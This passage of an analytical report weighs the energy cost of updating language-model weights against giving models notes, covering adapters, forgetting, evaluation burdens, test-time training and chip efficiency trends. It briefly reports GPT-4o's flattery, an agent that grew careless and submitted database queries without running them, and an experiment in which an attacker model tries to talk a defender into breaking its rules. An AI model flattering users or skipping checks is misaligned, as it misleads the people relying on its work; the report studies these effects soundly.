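Learning from deployment avoids part of this cost. In Cursor's loop, Composer had already generated its edits for paying users, so the company had to pay only for the training passes. The saving does not cover new attempts, so a provider that wants the model to try a customer's problem 32 more times has to pay to generate each one.

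Energy use per token also depends on how full the chip is, though for learning, the penalty for working on one person's data is smaller than one would infer from the figures for generating text. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared batches of 16 requests with single requests, each with a ten-token answer, on a model of about a billion weights. Batching cut the energy per generated token 6.3-fold with 512-token prompts, but only 1.17-fold with 4,096-token prompts, because one long prompt already kept the chip busy. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B, found that the energy per input token rose with batch size, since software pads the shorter prompts to match the longest. A provider that collects a day of someone's data before training on it should therefore waste little energy. Training on each 500-token message as it comes in could use several times as much energy per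 token.

### Why private weights are expensive to serve

The serious batching problem begins after the update. If every user had a full private copy of the model, generating text would again cost as much as it does at a batch size of one. Verma measured this at 47 times the cost at a batch size of 64 for Qwen3-8B, and 43 times for Qwen3-32B. No saving in training could make up for that increase. The exception is a customer large enough to fill a batch alone, such as a company running several hundred agents on the same private model.

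Adapters restore most of the sharing. The chip multiplies everyone's data by the frozen weights W in a single batch, then adds each person's correction from their B and A. *LoRA Without Regret* notes that common serving programs such as vLLM already do this. Adapters also take up far less space. The table compares a full copy of a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, with an adapter a hundred times smaller.

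| | Full private copy | Adapter 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Storage for one user | 2 terabytes | 20 gigabytes |
| Storage for a million users | 2 exabytes | 20 petabytes |
| Memory needed while learning | 16 terabytes | 2.3 terabytes, including the frozen model |
| Time to load at 50 gigabytes a second | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The learning row uses *LoRAFusion*'s formula of 2 bytes for each frozen weight and 32 for each adapter weight. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so full training of this model would need at least 114 H200s to hold its state, and adapter training would need 17. A provider can also train many people's adapters using one frozen copy in memory, whereas fully training a private model for each person would need 16 terabytes per person.

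An adapter still adds to the data the chip must fetch for each token, because its weights serve only one user. In a batch of 100 users, the chip fetches the frozen model once for everyone, so each user's share is a hundredth of the model's bytes. An adapter a hundredth the size of the model therefore doubles the weight data fetched per user. In larger batches, adapters of this size account for most of the weight traffic. They also take up memory that the chip could otherwise use for conversation history.

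Smaller adapters largely solve this, and they may have enough capacity. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has about 3 million weights, roughly 1/2,700 as many as the full model. Thinking Machines cites work showing that networks can store about two bits per weight, so that adapter could hold at most about 6 million bits. A hundred thousand tokens of text contain roughly 100,000 bits that the model could not already predict. Capacity therefore isn't a reason to give each user a large adapter, though this doesn't show that the training would make the model better at the user's work.

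### Learning something or looking it up

A forecaster can compare the energy an update uses with that of the lowest-energy alternative, which is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model a note. Suppose an agent finishes a project and has 100,000 tokens of records. Training on them in ten passes means processing a million tokens, each taking three times as much energy as reading a token, so the update uses as much energy as reading 3 million tokens. For an 8-billion-weight model that uses about 0.03 joules to read a token, that is about 94,000 joules, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for a little over two and a half hours.

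Alternatively, the agent could condense the records into a 5,000-token note and read it before answering each later query. Six hundred queries would then use as much energy as the update. In general,

break-even queries = (tokens learned × passes × cost ratio) ÷ (note length × relative cost of reading the note)

and here that is (100,000 × 10 × 3) ÷ (5,000 × 1) = 600.

The last term matters because providers can cache a passage, storing the results of reading it for reuse. If reading the note from the cache costs a tenth as much as reading it afresh, the update needs 6,000 queries to break even. A person who asks 20 questions a day would reach 600 in a month and 6,000 in ten months, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model and made the update useless.

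Comparing costs in dollars at Thinking Machines' prices gives similar results. The break-even for Inkling is 600 queries without caching and 3,000 with it, because the company charges a fifth of the normal price for cached reading. For Kimi-K3.1-Pro it is about 1,070 and 5,300. For Inkling 2 Small, where cached reading costs a tenth of the normal price, it is 1,000 and 10,000.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The reinforcement learning row assumes that the model makes 32 new attempts at the work in the records, that generating costs three times as much as reading, and that the model trains on each attempt once.

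| Change to the example | Break-even queries, note read afresh | Break-even queries, note cached at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 6,000 |
| One pass instead of ten | 60 | 600 |
| A 50,000-token note | 60 | 600 |
| An adapter, at twice the cost of reading | 400 | 4,000 |
| One replayed token for every new one | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Reading a million tokens of tests after the update | 800 | 8,000 |
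| Reinforcement learning with 32 attempts | 3,840 | 38,400 |

The number of passes, the length of the note and the price of cached reading can each change the answer tenfold, and reinforcement learning changes it about sixfold. The three-to-one ratio, which people usually argue about, would have to be wrong by a wide margin to matter as much. So a forecaster should give more weight to a method that learns a fact in a single pass than to a more efficient backward pass.

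The example somewhat overstates how many queries the update needs to break even, because it leaves out the energy a note uses after the model has read it. The note becomes part of the history that the chip has to fetch again for every token it generates. By Niu and colleagues' formula for the size of that history, Llama-3.1-8B keeps about 131 kilobytes for each token it has read. A 5,000-token note therefore adds about 0.66 gigabytes of fetching per generated token, which takes some 0.07 joules at the A100's rate, or 34 joules over a 500-token answer. Reading the note afresh takes about 157 joules and reading it from the cache about 16, so with caching, most of the note's energy use comes from these repeated fetches. Including them lowers the break-even from 6,000 queries to about 1,900 with caching, but only from 600 to about 490 without it.

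The same reasoning limits the size of the adapter. An adapter a hundred times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B would add about 8 joules to that 500-token answer, which is still less than the 50 joules the cached note uses. A rank-256 adapter for the same model has 700 million weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, and would add more than 70 joules. It would use more energy than the cached note on every query, so no number of queries would make up for the energy spent training it.

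### What this means for the twofold limit

Suppose a customer's agent reads 90,000 tokens a day and generates 10,000, and that generating a token costs three times as much as reading one, as before. Inference costs as much as reading 120,000 tokens. Training an adapter on the whole day's text in a single pass would cost as much as reading 200,000, bringing the total to about 2.7 times the cost of inference alone. Ten passes would bring it to nearly 18 times. To make ten passes and stay within the limit, the provider could train on only about 6,000 of the day's 100,000 tokens, and on fewer still if most of the agent's reading came from a cache. Keeping individual updates affordable therefore depends on selecting the right text to train on or making very few passes.

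Shared updates, by contrast, would add little to a large provider's compute. According to Google figures that Niu and colleagues cite, the company's products were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 107 trillion a day. A daily update that trained on 10 billion of those tokens in ten passes would take as much compute as reading 300 billion tokens, which is under 0.3 per cent of the day's volume. Even if testing and replay multiplied that compute by ten, the update would add about 3 per cent.

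## Checking whether energy is the real obstacle

Energy is probably not what keeps laboratories from updating their models every day, because a daily shared update would add only a few per cent to a large provider's compute. Individual updates come much closer to the energy limit, but their energy use depends mostly on how many passes, attempts and tests each lesson takes, and a better chip doesn't change those numbers. A forecaster therefore has to check what else could be holding online learning back before extrapolating joules per token.

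### Forgetting, with and without weight updates

Most explanations start with forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights, four train the weights, and two compress text into small add-ons or temporary weight changes. In the first test, the model had to learn three unrelated tasks in a row (tool use, questions about company finances, and biology), with 500 examples of each.

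The most severe forgetting occurred with GEPA, which leaves the weights unchanged and instead repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that score best. It improved the finance score by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The steadiest method was SDFT, which updates the weights by training the model on new examples while pulling it towards the answers its previous version would have given. It was the only method whose three final scores all matched or beat the untrained model's.

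SDFT did badly on a second test, which used facts that change. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on 500 changed facts at each step, and checked whether it still knew a set of unchanged facts. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. Its best score on changed facts was only 0.24, so anyone who needs current facts would probably do better with a search tool.

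Chen, Huang and colleagues (*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, 2026) found similar trouble with a much stronger model. They kept the weights of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash frozen and let three programs update its prompts, stored memories or surrounding code as it worked through a series of tasks. One series began with 50 requests that left out a necessary detail, which the agent had to ask the user for. The next 50 requests were similarly worded but complete, and asking lost marks. At first the agent asked in only about 5 per cent of the incomplete cases. One of the programs, GEPA, wrote new instructions that raised this to 29.8 per cent, and accuracy on those requests rose by 15.5 points. During the second batch, GEPA rewrote the instructions to favour acting immediately. The agent then asked only 11.2 per cent of the time and kept only 2.5 points of the gain.

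Another of the programs, ReasoningBank, adds each lesson to a separate store and retrieves the closest match, so it overwrites nothing. But complete and incomplete requests look so alike that, after the second batch, it matched 52 per cent of the incomplete ones to a lesson meant for complete ones. Accuracy on incomplete requests fell by 8 points.

Freezing the weights therefore doesn't get rid of forgetting, although a person can read a bad note and delete it. Laboratories can also use replay to reduce forgetting, and Cursor shipped new weights several times a day. Forgetting probably makes online learning worse without making it impossible.

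Dohare and colleagues found that networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. None of these experiments ran long enough to test for that, since the longest series in Chen and colleagues' study had 200 tasks. This loss probably matters little for the next few years, because an adapter lasts only until the next base model comes out, and a laboratory making daily shared updates could go back to a clean checkpoint every few months. It would matter a great deal if developers stopped releasing new base models and relied on one model that learned indefinitely.

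### How much experience a lesson takes

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave frozen models a written memory and tested them on 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and got four tries at each task, with the other tasks in between. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote down one "when this happens, do that" rule, which it could look up later. Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4 per cent of its tries without the memory and 17.0 per cent with it, and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved before. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

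Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and each result comes from a single run. Still, a rule written after one failure was often enough for an agent to succeed when the same task came back, but the rules did not help with other tasks. On the first try at each task, agents with memory did about as well as those without, even though the store already held lessons from most of the earlier tasks. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule.

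*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested weight updates on a skill that has to carry over to new situations. Qwen3-8B, the defender, had to follow a set of complicated rules while a second model tried, over several messages, to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Before any training, these attacks cut the defender's success rate from 54.3 to 27.2 per cent. The defender then got one attempt at each of 100 scenarios, because an agent at work usually can't go back and try again. One H100 ran the model while another trained an adapter for it on recent attempts.

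| Method | Final success (%) | Success on scenarios not yet met (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2 | – | – |
| Past examples in the context | 24.1 | 28.3 | 8.9 |
| Weights, REINFORCE++ | 43.9 | 37.0 | 8.3 |
| Weights, PPO | 49.0 | 37.6 | 5.4 |
| Weights, self-distillation | 75.2 | 61.2 | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from a score for each attempt. Self-distillation trains the model towards the answers it gives when it can also see written feedback, which contains more information than a score.

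A hundred attempts is very few for reinforcement learning, but it was enough because the training reused each attempt. With REINFORCE++, results improved as Fallah and colleagues kept attempts available for longer, up to 25 updates, beyond which training became unstable. With self-distillation, training remained stable at 50 updates. Reuse also means that a shortage of experience increases energy use, since every extra pass uses as much energy as the first.

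The comparison with in-context learning probably overstates the advantage of weight updates, because past examples made the small model slightly worse, whereas they help a lot in most other studies. Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they would not have detected damage to the model's other abilities. But the model did get much better at scenarios it had not seen before, which the bank agents' rules didn't achieve.

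### Unclear feedback

In both of those experiments the agent learned from reliable feedback. One program compared the bank's database with the correct result, and another checked whether the defender had followed its rules. When Tablan and colleagues replaced the corrections with a simple right-or-wrong verdict, Mistral Large reached only 10.3 per cent and solved 5 of the 84 previously unsolved tasks instead of 22. That verdict was still always accurate, and real users' reactions are not.

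*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a test with very noisy feedback. The model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, training on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. Share prices move for many reasons that aren't in the report, so a good argument often gets a bad score. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes several attempts and reinforces those that beat the group's average, made predictions worse for both past and future years. Yet GRPO had been the best weight-training method at learning changes on the Wikipedia test, where answers are either right or wrong. SDFT damaged the model's knowledge of stable facts, but raised its accuracy on future years' share prices from around 50 per cent to about 62 per cent.

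A developer would therefore need to know what kind of feedback a job produces before choosing how to learn from it. Some jobs produce more useful feedback than they seem to. When an employee edits an AI's draft before sending it, the edit is a correction, and Tablan and colleagues list it among the signals that ordinary work already generates. In other jobs, such as giving advice, the outcome may arrive months later or never.

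### Testing every new version

Tablan and colleagues count new evaluation and safety checks among the heavy burdens of any weight update. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) illustrates why such checks have to be broad. Saka trained open models on sentences that stated facts. In an ordinary chat, the models recalled 30 per cent of the facts, compared with 80 per cent when the facts were in the context. Their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 36 to 38 points, however small the dose of training. Testing only whether the models had learned the facts would have missed most of the damage.

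Edits to a prompt can cause hidden damage too. After two batches of database work, and before any of the incomplete requests had appeared, GEPA's instructions had lowered Gemini's accuracy on those requests by 6.8 points. Repeating a model's safety tests every time somebody's saved notes change would be absurd, and nobody seems to do it. It makes some sense to be less strict about notes than about weight updates, because a provider can inspect a note and remove it, and the weights are still the ones it tested.

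Chen and colleagues' procedure illustrates how many runs thorough testing can take. After every 50 tasks in their longest series, they tested the agent on 50 new tasks of each of four kinds, eight times each. Each round of testing therefore took 1,600 runs, or 32 for every task the agent had learned from. Even with that many runs, if all 400 on one kind of task were independent, an accuracy near 50 per cent would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Halving the error would take four times as many runs.

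A laboratory with hundreds of millions of users can afford to test an update shared by all of them. The difficulty is time, because people can't review a new model properly in a day, and some faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, come to light only when people use the model. Testing a separate update for each user would take too much compute. A provider that ran 32 test tasks for every real one would far exceed the twofold energy limit, even without any legally required re-testing. Individual updates therefore need either tests that use much less compute or some guarantee that an adapter can't do much harm.

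### Updating weights while reading

The weight updates discussed so far happen after the model finishes a task. In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights while it processes its input. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on this approach and describes it as dissolving the line between training and inference.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model with 3 billion weights that attends directly to only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates weights in the last quarter of its layers with a training step based on how well it predicted those tokens. The weights then retain the gist of text that has left the attention window. An ordinary model gains little from such steps because it wasn't trained for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates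 during training and adjust the starting weights so that the model predicts well after updating.

On an H100, this model read a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as a full-attention model and predicted the next token slightly better. But it was much worse at recalling details, retrieving a pass-key hidden in a text of that length 6 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for full attention. Training was also 3.4 times slower with 8,000-token texts, the length Tandon and colleagues used for most of it, because simulating an update requires computing gradients of gradients.

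Other methods reduce this overhead. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates only the last weight matrix in each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The update multiplies activations from the forward pass by a target based on the next token, so it needs no backward pass through the whole network. Adding this method to an existing model with 4 billion weights, with some further training, improved its results on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) similarly computes the update from stored activations before the model starts its answer. Poor recall may not be permanent either. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports more than 90 per cent accuracy at finding a pass-key in texts eight times as long as those used in training, with models of up to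 1.3 billion weights.

Nested learning, a Google proposal, gives different parts of the network different update speeds. The fast parts learn new material, and the slow ones retain what is worth keeping. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on this research, describes an experiment in which a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from the text it was given. An ordinary model lost most of its Manchu after learning Kalamang, while a version with three update speeds kept nearly all of it. The largest model trained from scratch this way had 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers also converted an existing model with 8 billion. Sparse memory fine-tuning instead updates only the few memory slots that a given text uses.

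Saka tried the simplest version, taking training steps on unmodified models of up to 27 billion weights. Reading with updates took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as reading without them. This is close to the 1.5 times expected from counting operations, since the forward pass takes 2N and a backward pass through a quarter of the layers takes a quarter of 4N, for a total of 3N. However, Saka's program re-reads the previous 2,048 tokens for every 128 new ones. A provider would avoid most of that work with a cache, so the overhead compared with cached reading could be much larger.

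The benefits were small. Updating cut the prediction loss on books by 5 to 8 per cent for models with ordinary attention, and by less than 1 per cent for newer hybrid models, whose layers already adapt to the text. On eight benchmarks, Saka let the models see only the end of a document and then asked about all of it. Updating the weights recovered none of the lost accuracy, because they had captured the document's style and vocabulary but not its contents.

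Most of these methods also discard the changes when the text ends. Feng and colleagues' method hardly changed the scores in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, where it was reset after every input. So test-time training in its current form is an alternative to long context, and wouldn't answer the individual-update question. It does make energy look like less of an obstacle, since a model running on ordinary accelerators can update part of itself every thousand tokens and still read long texts faster than a standard model. The main gap is that nobody has published results like these for a model near frontier size.

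### Whether notes will be good enough

The essay on the continual learning overhang also sets out the case for leaving the weights alone. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying how birds flap, and developers may likewise get everything they need from large context windows, good retrieval and stronger base models. Notes also work immediately and remain usable after a change of model. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral Large did better with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 (28.9 per cent) than with its own (17.0 per cent). Sonnet, which is much stronger, also improved with Mistral's notes, from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent. An adapter trained for one of these models would not have worked on the other.

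The essay replies that a context window is always limited and that a model reading notes mostly recombines ideas it already has, while changing its weights might let it form new ones. People's skills seem to work this way. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how they know, and a new nurse can't learn this from the ward's written guidelines.

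Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much frontier models improve from experience without weight updates. Each of their six tasks is a series of problems with a hidden pattern, such as an oddly organised database or a poker opponent's habits. They ran each system with and without its past experience and reported the difference as a share of the possible improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in the context, did best, at 25.4 per cent, and cost $30.4 per run. Dedicated memory systems did worse. One of them, ACE, gained 8.6 per cent and cost $62.8 per run. Agents often held on to a wrong early conclusion despite feedback that contradicted it. In the epidemiology task, hardly any system learned anything, although experts had judged the pattern learnable.

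Three-quarters of the possible improvement therefore remained, though nobody knows how much of it any method could achieve. Asawa and colleagues didn't test weight updates, so their results don't show whether they would help.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks across four settings, running the tasks in each setting in five orders and scoring each task before the model could learn from it. The model learned by keeping past attempts in its context, by training an adapter, or by both. The table shows success rates for GRPO and for the best of four ways of choosing which attempts to keep.

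| Setting | No learning (%) | Weights only (%) | Context only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a Python library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

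Context gave more than twice the improvement that weight updates did. Adding weight updates to context raised the average by 2.2 points, which is small next to standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. But adding GRPO improved the average for all four ways of choosing attempts, by as much as 6.3 points, so the effect is probably real. Self-distillation, which did best in Fallah and colleagues' experiment, was slightly worse than no learning when used alone.

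Past attempts in context and reinforcement learning taught the agent different things. With past attempts in view, it spent fewer steps looking things up, but it also became careless and increasingly submitted database queries without running them first. Reinforcement learning restored the checking without restoring the needless lookups. A note saying "always run the query before submitting it" might also have restored the checking, even though this looks like a skill that belongs in the weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues stored raw transcripts, not advice, so their experiment can't show whether written advice would have been enough. The training also used 16 parallel attempts at each task, which a deployed agent rarely has.

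Saka found a way to move a written lesson into a model's weights. The model first labels new examples with the lesson in its prompt, and an adapter then learns to give the same labels without the lesson. On 100 test games, two models scored 0.83 and 0.88 this way, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 with the lesson in the prompt, and their mathematical performance didn't suffer. Because the adapter learns to copy the prompted model, it can't be expected to do better than that model, only to save the energy of reading the lesson.

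The experiments favour notes for anything an agent needs to know about its surroundings, such as a bank's policies or the layout of a codebase. Weight updates look more promising for behaviour that improves with practice, if a program can score the attempts. They did clearly better only at resisting an adaptive attacker, where a fixed list of tricks to watch for would soon be out of date. That was one narrow task, and every experiment that compared weight updates with notes or past attempts used a small model, with 8 or 9 billion weights. Larger models may be much better at writing and following notes, as Sonnet's larger gain at the simulated bank suggests. Shared updates that improve general skills are therefore likely to arrive well before private updates that learn a particular customer's facts.

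Cheaper energy would allow more attempts, more replay and larger tests. It would also make notes cheaper, and it would not help when a customer never says what went wrong. Both the break-even point between an update and a note and the twofold limit on individual updates are ratios, so a chip that halved the energy of both reading and training would not change them.

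## Projecting ordinary accelerators forward

Better chips could still change the forecast in two ways. Updates might use so little energy that providers stop caring how they compare with inference, or the energy needed for learning might fall faster than the energy needed for inference. A forecaster can estimate the first from the trend in chip efficiency. The second depends on whether chip makers are designing for learning or for inference.

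### The measured trend

Engineers measure a chip's energy efficiency in operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The number of years needed for a given gain is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 40 per cent a year, a tenfold gain takes ln 10 ÷ ln 1.4, or 6.8 years.

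The published rates differ. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the figure of 40 per cent a year, which would double efficiency in just over two years, but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or only 29 per cent a year. It also reports that the B200, released in 2024, performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, or 32 per cent growth a year. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found a doubling time of 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs, or 26 per cent a year.

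*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a set of slides by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports a far larger gain of 1,250-fold in 12 years, or 81 per cent a year. The gain is larger mainly because Dally lets the number format change, from 32-bit on the oldest chip to four-bit on the newest.

### Which gains can continue

Dally splits the improvement into five parts. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence below.

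| Source of the gain | Factor over 12 years | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 32 | Nearly used up |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | Nearly used up |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | Continuing slowly |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | Some room left |
| Larger chips | 2 | Adds speed, not efficiency |

These factors multiply to 4,800, close to the 5,000-fold speedup that Dally reports. Efficiency rose only a quarter as much because the chips' power draw also rose about fourfold.

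Lower precision saves so much energy because the circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. Lemieux and Overton (2026) explain in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* that Nvidia's four-bit format has only 16 values, from −6 to 6, so each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks them together. In narrow formats, multiplication now uses less energy than addition. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below four bits.

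Learning also gains less from narrow number formats than inference does. Gradients vary over a wider range than weights or activations, so engineers who train in eight bits usually give them a separate format with more range and less precision. The weights being updated need finer steps than four bits allow.

Better instructions saved energy by cutting overhead. Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs uses about 30 picojoules. When the instruction does a single multiply-and-add, which uses 1.5 picojoules, the overhead is 20 times the energy used for arithmetic. Nvidia's matrix instructions do so much arithmetic at once that the overhead falls to 16 per cent of the arithmetic energy, and eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about a seventh of the total.

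Without the gains from precision and instructions, Dally's 1,250-fold improvement shrinks to about threefold, or 10 per cent a year. Continuing at 40 per cent therefore requires new design ideas. In the slides, Dally forecasts about ten times more efficiency from sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gives no date. If transistors keep improving at their old pace, the total improvement would be about 38 per cent a year if those gains take ten years, and about 23 per cent if they take twenty. Dally's employer sells the chips, so the forecast may well be optimistic.

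Google's latest chips improved at a faster rate, but over only one generation. Vahdat reports up to twice the performance per watt of the previous TPU. Some of that gain seems to come from switching to four-bit arithmetic, and Google can't reduce precision like this many times.

### How far conventional chips could go

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the least energy that a conventional digital chip could use for a four-bit operation. They added the energy for switching transistors, assuming 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation, to the energy for charging the wires between them, which depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. They randomly sampled each quantity many times from a plausible range. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which they converted to about 207 times the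 H100's efficiency at 16 bits.

The remaining gain is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. A trend of 40 per cent a year from the H100's release in 2022 would reach a 40-fold gain around 2033 and the central estimate of 200-fold around 2038.

The conversion to 16 bits assumes that operations on numbers four times as long take 16 times the energy. On real chips the factor has been closer to four, so comparing at four bits directly is safer. The B200 does 20 quadrillion four-bit operations a second at roughly 1,000 watts, or 20 trillion per joule. That is still about 235 times short of the limit, so newer chips have not made the estimate obsolete.

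*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit much closer, at around 100 femtojoules (a tenth of a picojoule) per operation, and describes the long-run trend as flattening. The H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so this limit would leave only a sevenfold gain at that precision. The limit can't apply to every number format, because the B200 already uses about 50 femtojoules for a four-bit operation. A small Nvidia test chip in Dally's slides used about 10, with half of its inputs set to zero.

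### Moving data

Ho and colleagues based their wire lengths on the arithmetic circuits and left out the longer connection to main memory. Moving data over that connection uses far more energy than the arithmetic, as the A100's figures showed. For chips made with 7-nanometre technology, Lemieux and Overton put the energy for multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers at 0.32 picojoules. They put the energy for reading one such number from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to accelerators, at 88 picojoules, about 270 times as much.

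Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but they do little to reduce the energy needed to move data across a chip. That energy depends on the capacitance of the wires, which Ho and colleagues found had stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. They list 0.6 picojoules for sending one bit across a chip, so sending a 16-bit number takes nearly 10 picojoules, about 30 times as much as the arithmetic done on it.

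Memory is becoming more energy-efficient, but slowly. Lemieux and Overton's figure works out at about 5.5 picojoules per bit for the second generation of high-bandwidth memory, and *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites 3.44 for a recent generation. *RPU* also models a redesigned memory that reaches 1.45 by cutting each module's capacity by a factor of 192.

Sharing each fetch of the weights among users helps far more, as the earlier measurements showed. Fetching a 7-billion-weight model's weights takes 2.24 joules per generated token with one user and a low-power memory that uses 20 picojoules per bit. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) treats this figure as an insurmountable bound, but more users or more efficient memory would lower it.

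Learning already uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so it is the kind of work that should benefit most from more efficient arithmetic. But arithmetic accounts for only part of its energy use. At the H100's peak efficiency, the arithmetic for reading one token with an 8-billion-weight model takes about 0.011 joules. Reading a token took a measured 0.03 joules on the similar H200, so nearly two-thirds of the energy went to moving data, idle circuits or slow software.

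Suppose all of that remainder is data movement. If arithmetic improved 207-fold and data movement 2.4-fold, as in the redesigned memory, the total would fall by a factor of about 3.7. A tenfold reduction would need data movement to improve at least 6.5-fold, however good the arithmetic became. Data movement will therefore probably limit progress before arithmetic does, although the arithmetic limit gets most of the attention. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion about inference, where the chip's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory.

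Designers can avoid some data movement between chips by keeping everything on one very large piece of silicon. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that sending data 161 millimetres across Cerebras's CS-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, used 34,454 times less energy per byte than sending data between two H100s. Wires alone can't explain that gap, because 161 millimetres of wire should take about 10 picojoules per bit by Ho and colleagues' figures, and an ordinary link between chips takes 1 to 10. The ratio is probably so large because much of each H100 is switched on during a transfer. The advantage applies only when the model fits on a single wafer.

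### Years to a tenfold cheaper update

The table starts from December 2026 and projects when the best accelerator will use a tenth of today's energy to make the same update to the same model.

| Case | Gain per year | Years to tenfold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors only | 10% | 25 | 2052 |
| Slow (doubling every 3.0 years) | 26% | 10.0 | Late 2036 |
| Middle (Epoch AI's 40 per cent) | 40% | 6.8 | Autumn 2033 |
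| Fast (the last 12 years, all gains included) | 81% | 3.9 | Autumn 2030 |

The fast case needs another source of savings as large as the move from 32-bit to four-bit numbers, and nobody has identified one. The evidence suggests an outcome between the slow and middle cases. If progress falls below that range, data movement is the most likely reason.

Older chips and larger models both push the practical date later. Laboratories keep old chips in use, and Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The average chip in use therefore trails the best by perhaps two years. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that larger models and the extra demand they attract have more than offset the savings from efficiency. If the frontier model of 2033 uses ten times as many weights per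 token, learning from a token will take as much energy as it does now.

It is also unclear how much a tenfold saving would be worth to a provider. In the earlier example, updating an 8-billion-weight model took 94,000 joules, which costs about a quarter of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth of its purchase price, so the update's share of the chip's price might add another two or three cents. These sums are small, and companies still don't offer such updates as a routine service. The saving would matter more for a frontier model, which uses many more weights per token.

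### Inference gets cheaper too

The energy needed to use notes instead of weight updates is also falling every year. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually in recent years, through software and hardware improvements together. Better chips account for only a small part of this drop. Most of it must come from smaller models that do the same job and from better serving software, and some of those gains, such as fuller batches for generating text, don't reduce the energy used for training.

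Hardware may also be improving faster for inference than for training. According to a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. These figures measure speed, not energy, but training would have gained less because it depends more on raw computation.

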